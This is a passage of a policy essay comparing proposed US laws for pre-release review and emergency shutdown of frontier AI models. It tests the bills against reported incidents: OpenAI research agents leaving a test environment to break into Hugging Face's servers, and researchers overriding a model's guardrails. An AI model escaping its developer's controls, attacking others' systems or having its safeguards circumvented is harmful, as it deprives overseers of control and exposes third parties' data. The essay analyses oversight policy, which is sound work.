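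| Who must be convinced | The NSA | The Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Commerce, then a federal judge in Washington |
| Standard | The developer has carried out the NSA's recommendations | An incident has occurred | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
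| Time limits | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 | The operator reports an incident within 15 days of learning of it | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment |
| Penalties | MeriTalk mentions none | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | CNA mentions none |
| Appeal | MeriTalk mentions none | To DHS, then to a federal appeals court | Presumably the ordinary appeal to a higher court |

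The revenue test in the Kill Switch Act may exclude new models by accident. The operator must have earned the $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, no model could be covered in the year of its release, because it would have earned nothing the year before. DHS could read the phrase more broadly, or fix the problem in the annual update of definitions that the bill requires.

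Anthropic says its draft reflects the Advanced AI Framework it published in June. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the same figure as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that the framework also proposed fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue.

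The draft's list of risks is narrower than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in June. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted mandatory outside testing in four areas, the fourth being automated research that could accelerate the other three. The reported grounds for blocking a model leave out automated research, which is significant because a developer could use a model that can automate research internally for months before any of the listed dangers became imminent.

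CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The act would let the Commerce Secretary issue the emergency order without first going to a judge. Anthropic had been subject to a Commerce order four months earlier, which gave it a commercial reason to want a judge involved and direct experience of what can go wrong without one.

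### Hugging Face and the exception for tests

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) calls the break-in "the breach behind the bill". But the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, before either company had disclosed the attack. That may be why the bill fits the attack so badly.

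A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, so OpenAI could argue that the exception covers all of it. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment once they were on another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a fair chance of winning.

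The bill also covers only systems that an operator makes available to others, which excludes the internal research model behind most of the attack. At about that time, OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents, but Sol had brought in no revenue in 2025.

Testers do need some exception. If every test that provoked bad behaviour counted as an incident, developers would have a reason to test less. If Tern stops the pumps in a sealed copy of a waterworks, the test has worked and nobody needs to report it to DHS. But the exception should cover only what happens inside the test environment, not an attack on a real waterworks. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer to this limit, because its exclusion applies only to deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit.

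The American AI Security Act would also have missed the attack, because the NSA's review comes before release and OpenAI did not plan to release the research model. The NSA might have examined Sol, but it would have looked at what Sol could do for a customer, while the attack depended on how OpenAI ran its own tests.

The incident fits the type of event covered by Anthropic's draft quite well, since the agents both evaded their developer's controls and carried out a cyberattack. But Commerce would also have had to persuade a judge that the agents were about to cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That would have been difficult, because the agents read private data and injured nobody. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* points out that none of the year's reported incidents caused harm on the scale the draft requires. A lawyer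 for Commerce could argue that hundreds of coordinated agents might have done far worse next time, but that would not show that the harm was imminent.

Better wording would not have stopped the attack, because nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered a shutdown in time. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Even if the Kill Switch Act had applied, the report would not have been due until 4 August. An order at that point could have prevented a repeat.

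### Fable and the June suspension

The June case is almost the reverse, because the model was on sale and nobody had shown that it had caused damage. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that officials were worried about reports that users could override Fable's guardrails. Officials were also worried about foreign spies.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have examined Fable before launch. That is the right time to look for a weak safeguard, but the NSA might have missed this one, because government testers had already attacked Fable's safeguards before launch and Amazon's researchers still got around them. The NSA's review would have been over by the time Amazon called, and MeriTalk describes no power to recall a model after release.

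The NSA could have asked for more caution in advance, for example by recommending that Anthropic release Fable to a few hundred companies first. It might well have done this, since it reportedly favoured emergency controls before the launch. The bill would then have replaced a sudden shutdown with a slower release, which would have been better for customers who had built products on Fable.

The Kill Switch Act would have given DHS no clear power to act. Amazon's researchers had made Fable do something it should have refused to do, which is different from Fable escaping control or resisting a shutdown. The researchers were probably also doing what the bill calls structured testing. DHS would have had to wait until an attacker used the same method and caused $100 million in damage, and even then it would have had to show that Fable's conduct was "unintended".

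Under Anthropic's draft, Lutnick would have needed a judge's approval. Commerce would have presented Amazon's findings and any secret intelligence it had, and Anthropic would have replied that less capable models could find the same flaws. On the public evidence, Commerce would probably have lost. The fear of foreign spies would have counted only if officials could link it to an imminent cyberattack or another danger listed in the draft.

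The government never published the evidence needed to judge whether that is a good result. If Fable was about as dangerous as its rivals, the judge would have spared millions of people an 18-day shutdown. If officials knew that someone was preparing a serious attack, they could have shown the judge the evidence in private. The draft would have failed only if officials had good reason to worry but could not show that a disaster was close.

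### From licences to reviews

Requiring approval before release had prominent support in 2023. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that May that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licence from developers that broke safety standards. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent oversight body would issue licences. But in May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

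In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require large developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the text before the U.S. Congress. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said in The Washington Times (2025) that AI "should not be released until we know it's safe".

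In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a milder penalty, under which a developer whose model failed a security review would lose access to government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Trump's executive order of 2 June made review voluntary. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the review period had reportedly shrunk from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. In his *Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Gottheimer called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth".

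The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions from April onwards nevertheless amounted to a licensing regime. If so, the United States already has some of the drawbacks of licensing, but no published criteria or proper way to appeal. That makes a statute more attractive, even to people who dislike licences.

### The case for approval before release

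The argument starts from the claim that a frontier model could do very serious harm soon after its release. That claim is now fairly easy to accept for cyberattacks, since OpenAI itself placed Astra at its Critical level. It is less certain for biological weapons, because nobody knows how much a model's advice would help a novice in a real laboratory.

The argument also depends on the claim that a later shutdown could not prevent the harm. This is clearly true of a model with open weights, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. A review before release may therefore be the government's only chance to influence such a model. The claim is only partly true of a hosted model such as Fable, which Anthropic switched off within hours of receiving the order. The Kill Switch Act covers systems offered through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism",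 which companies can already turn off.

A review must then find enough flaws to justify the delay. Suppose one model in 50 has a flaw that would cost the public $20 billion after release, and the NSA finds half of these flaws. The review saves an average of $200 million per model. If people lose $5 million in benefits for each day they wait for a model, a 30-day review costs $150 million, which is less than it saves. A 60-day review costs $300 million, which is too much unless the NSA finds many more flaws in the extra month. If the NSA finds only a quarter of the flaws, the review saves $100 million, and even a 30-day review costs more than it saves.

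Finally, the authority has to make better decisions than the developer would. The developer gains from release, but a government reviewer is biased toward delay. Everyone will know her mistake if she approves a model that causes a disaster, but probably nobody will trace hospital hacks to her decision to delay a model that would have helped hospitals repair their software.

These premises support a short mandatory review of models with dangerous capabilities, especially those whose weights the developer plans to publish. Nobody yet knows what would count as proof that a model is safe, so the premises don't support requiring every developer to provide it.

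### Thalidomide and the 737 MAX

American drug law once had a default much like the one in Gottheimer's bill. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. But if the FDA did not act within 60 days, the manufacturer could normally start selling the drug.

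In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She doubted the evidence and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which each time restarted the period after which approval would be automatic. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked.

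The longest review under the American AI Security Act would also last 60 days. A developer could release its model if the review wasn't finished by the deadline, which protects developers from an agency that doesn't answer. But if three developers submitted models in the same month and the NSA had testers for only two, the third model could go on sale without a completed review, however dangerous it was. It would be safer to let a developer whose review was late ask a judge for permission to release.

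Medicine is otherwise an imperfect comparison. A drug has a stated use and dose, and a clinical trial can measure whether patients get better. Tern has thousands of uses, and its customers keep finding more. A drug also stays the same after approval, while a developer may change its model every few weeks.

Aviation looks more similar to AI, partly because its regulator depends on manufacturers' knowledge. According to Fudan University's summary of his proposals, Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on aviation safety, with mandatory tests, outside audits and a government power to block a model. Recent aviation history includes a serious warning for that approach.

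The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised employees of an aircraft manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development and later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

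The FAA had good reason to delegate, because it could never employ enough engineers to check every part, but delegation failed because the agency did not know enough to notice what Boeing had left out. An AI regulator would start with the same lack of knowledge, and its approval could lead the public to trust a review that had missed the most important fact. The evaluators in Anthropic's draft would at least work for separate organisations, although the developer could still pay them.

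The MAX also shows why a regulator that grants approvals needs emergency powers. The FAA had approved the aircraft as safe, but it could still ground it. It did so three days after the second crash, later than China and the EU, and kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months. The NSA would need the same power to act after approving a model, or a partner agency that had it.

### Tests, updates and newcomers

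The most serious objection to the NSA review is that there is no agreed safety test. Aviation regulators can work towards a stated probability of catastrophic failure, but AI testers have no such standard, and those who find no dangerous behaviour may only have asked the wrong questions. Supporters can reply that a review can catch an obvious danger without proving that a model is safe. If Tern writes working attacks on pump controllers in 14 of 200 attempts, the NSA can ask for stronger safeguards without a general theory of safety. This is a good reply, but it justifies a power to object when tests find a specific danger more than it justifies a general duty to obtain approval.

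Delay would be worse for updates than for the first release. If Tern's developer made a substantial change every two months, six 30-day reviews would take 180 days a year. If every review were extended, Tern would always be under review. Even repairs could have to wait, since a new safety filter like the one Anthropic added to Fable might count as a substantial modification. The regulations should let developers install security repairs immediately and show them to the NSA afterwards.

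Established companies can also bear a delay more easily. OpenAI can sell its previous model while the NSA examines the next one, but a company with no earlier product earns nothing for up to two months. A cost threshold would protect most small firms, but not a newcomer that has borrowed heavily to train its first large model. Senator Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) would instead define coverage by capability. It would cover models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public health. Capability is a better measure of danger than cost, but a developer may not know whether its model is covered until somebody has tested it.

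Developers can partly avoid the objection about tests by asking the NSA early what worries it, but that doesn't solve the problem of internal use. A developer may use a new model for its own research for months before selling it, often with weaker safeguards than customers would get, and the model could be stolen or escape during that time. A review tied to release begins too late to address those risks. It might even encourage a developer to keep its best model inside the company, where nobody has to approve it.

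The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The pause would cover internal models, but it would also stop much harmless work while Congress set up the agency. A narrower rule could require a review when a model reached a dangerous capability, whether or not the developer planned to release it.

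### An agency, a security service or a court

According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has cleared staff and knows how foreign governments attack computer systems. Its expertise in biological weapons is less obvious, so it would need help from other agencies.

The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, which gives it a conflict of interest. An intelligence service can exploit the unknown software flaws that a model finds until someone repairs them. The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use. After someone leaked the NSA's tool for exploiting it, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. Given that history, the NSA should have to report any serious software flaws that a model finds during testing. The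 NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which was still in a legal dispute with Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Developers that refuse military uses of their models might reasonably doubt that they would get a neutral review.

DHS would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which works with the utilities and hospitals that an attack would harm. CISA has less experience judging frontier models. It may also be understaffed, since Senate appropriators want to give it more than $60 million to fill critical positions.

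DHS could move quickly under the Kill Switch Act. If it ordered Tern's developer to shut Tern down at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027, the developer would have until noon on Wednesday to ask DHS to reconsider. DHS would then have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would fail. The developer would have until 30 April to take the case to the appeals court in Washington, but Tern would stay off in the meantime unless that court intervened. Defying the order for 11 days could cost up to $220 million, which is more than the fine that made delay the cheaper choice for Tern's developer in the earlier example.

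This procedure is better than the one Anthropic faced in June, because DHS would have to tell Congress what it had decided and why. But the developer would have no right to written reasons, and silence would count as a refusal. The bill should require a short explanation within the same five days.

A judge would have to give reasons and, at least before making a lasting order, hear the developer. Judges know little about AI, but they already decide cases about medicines and aircraft with the help of competing experts. Federal courts can also act quickly. They can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, and the order normally lasts up to 14 days.

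The choice also affects who wins a close case, and the same evidence could lead to opposite results. Under Anthropic's draft, a model stays on sale until Commerce has persuaded a judge. Under the Kill Switch Act, the model shuts down first, and the appeals court would probably ask whether DHS had acted reasonably, without deciding the question again.

An agency is better suited to act in the first few days, when the facts are uncertain and an attack may be under way, while a court is better suited to decide whether the model should stay shut down. Neither is a good substitute for testers before release, since a judge can only weigh evidence already gathered. The NSA could gather that evidence, but CISA or Commerce should make the final decision so that an intelligence service does not secretly decide which products the public may buy.

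### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before that date, but on 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Gottheimer's bill went to two other committees less than two months before the deadline, so both bills will probably have to be reintroduced.

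Both sponsors will be in a better position in January. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, and Gottheimer has named national security and critical infrastructure as subjects for early legislation. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, will co-chair a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety, according to Lau and colleagues. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject in their own committees. That could slow the two bills, since three committees already share jurisdiction over them.

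In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have their own draft. It was nearly finished in July when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it, according to a Punchbowl report summarised by Newsquawk. They reportedly disagreed about whether the Commerce Department should have a continuing power to seek injunctions. Anthropic was still circulating its own draft in October, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* in The News International. That draft needs a member of Congress to introduce it.

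President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", could veto any of these bills. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans, including Lawler and Moran, are already sponsors. An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56 percent of voters, but many of them may have been thinking about electricity costs. A review with a firm deadline, or a shutdown power that a judge must confirm, is more likely than a general licence to win the Republican votes needed for an override.
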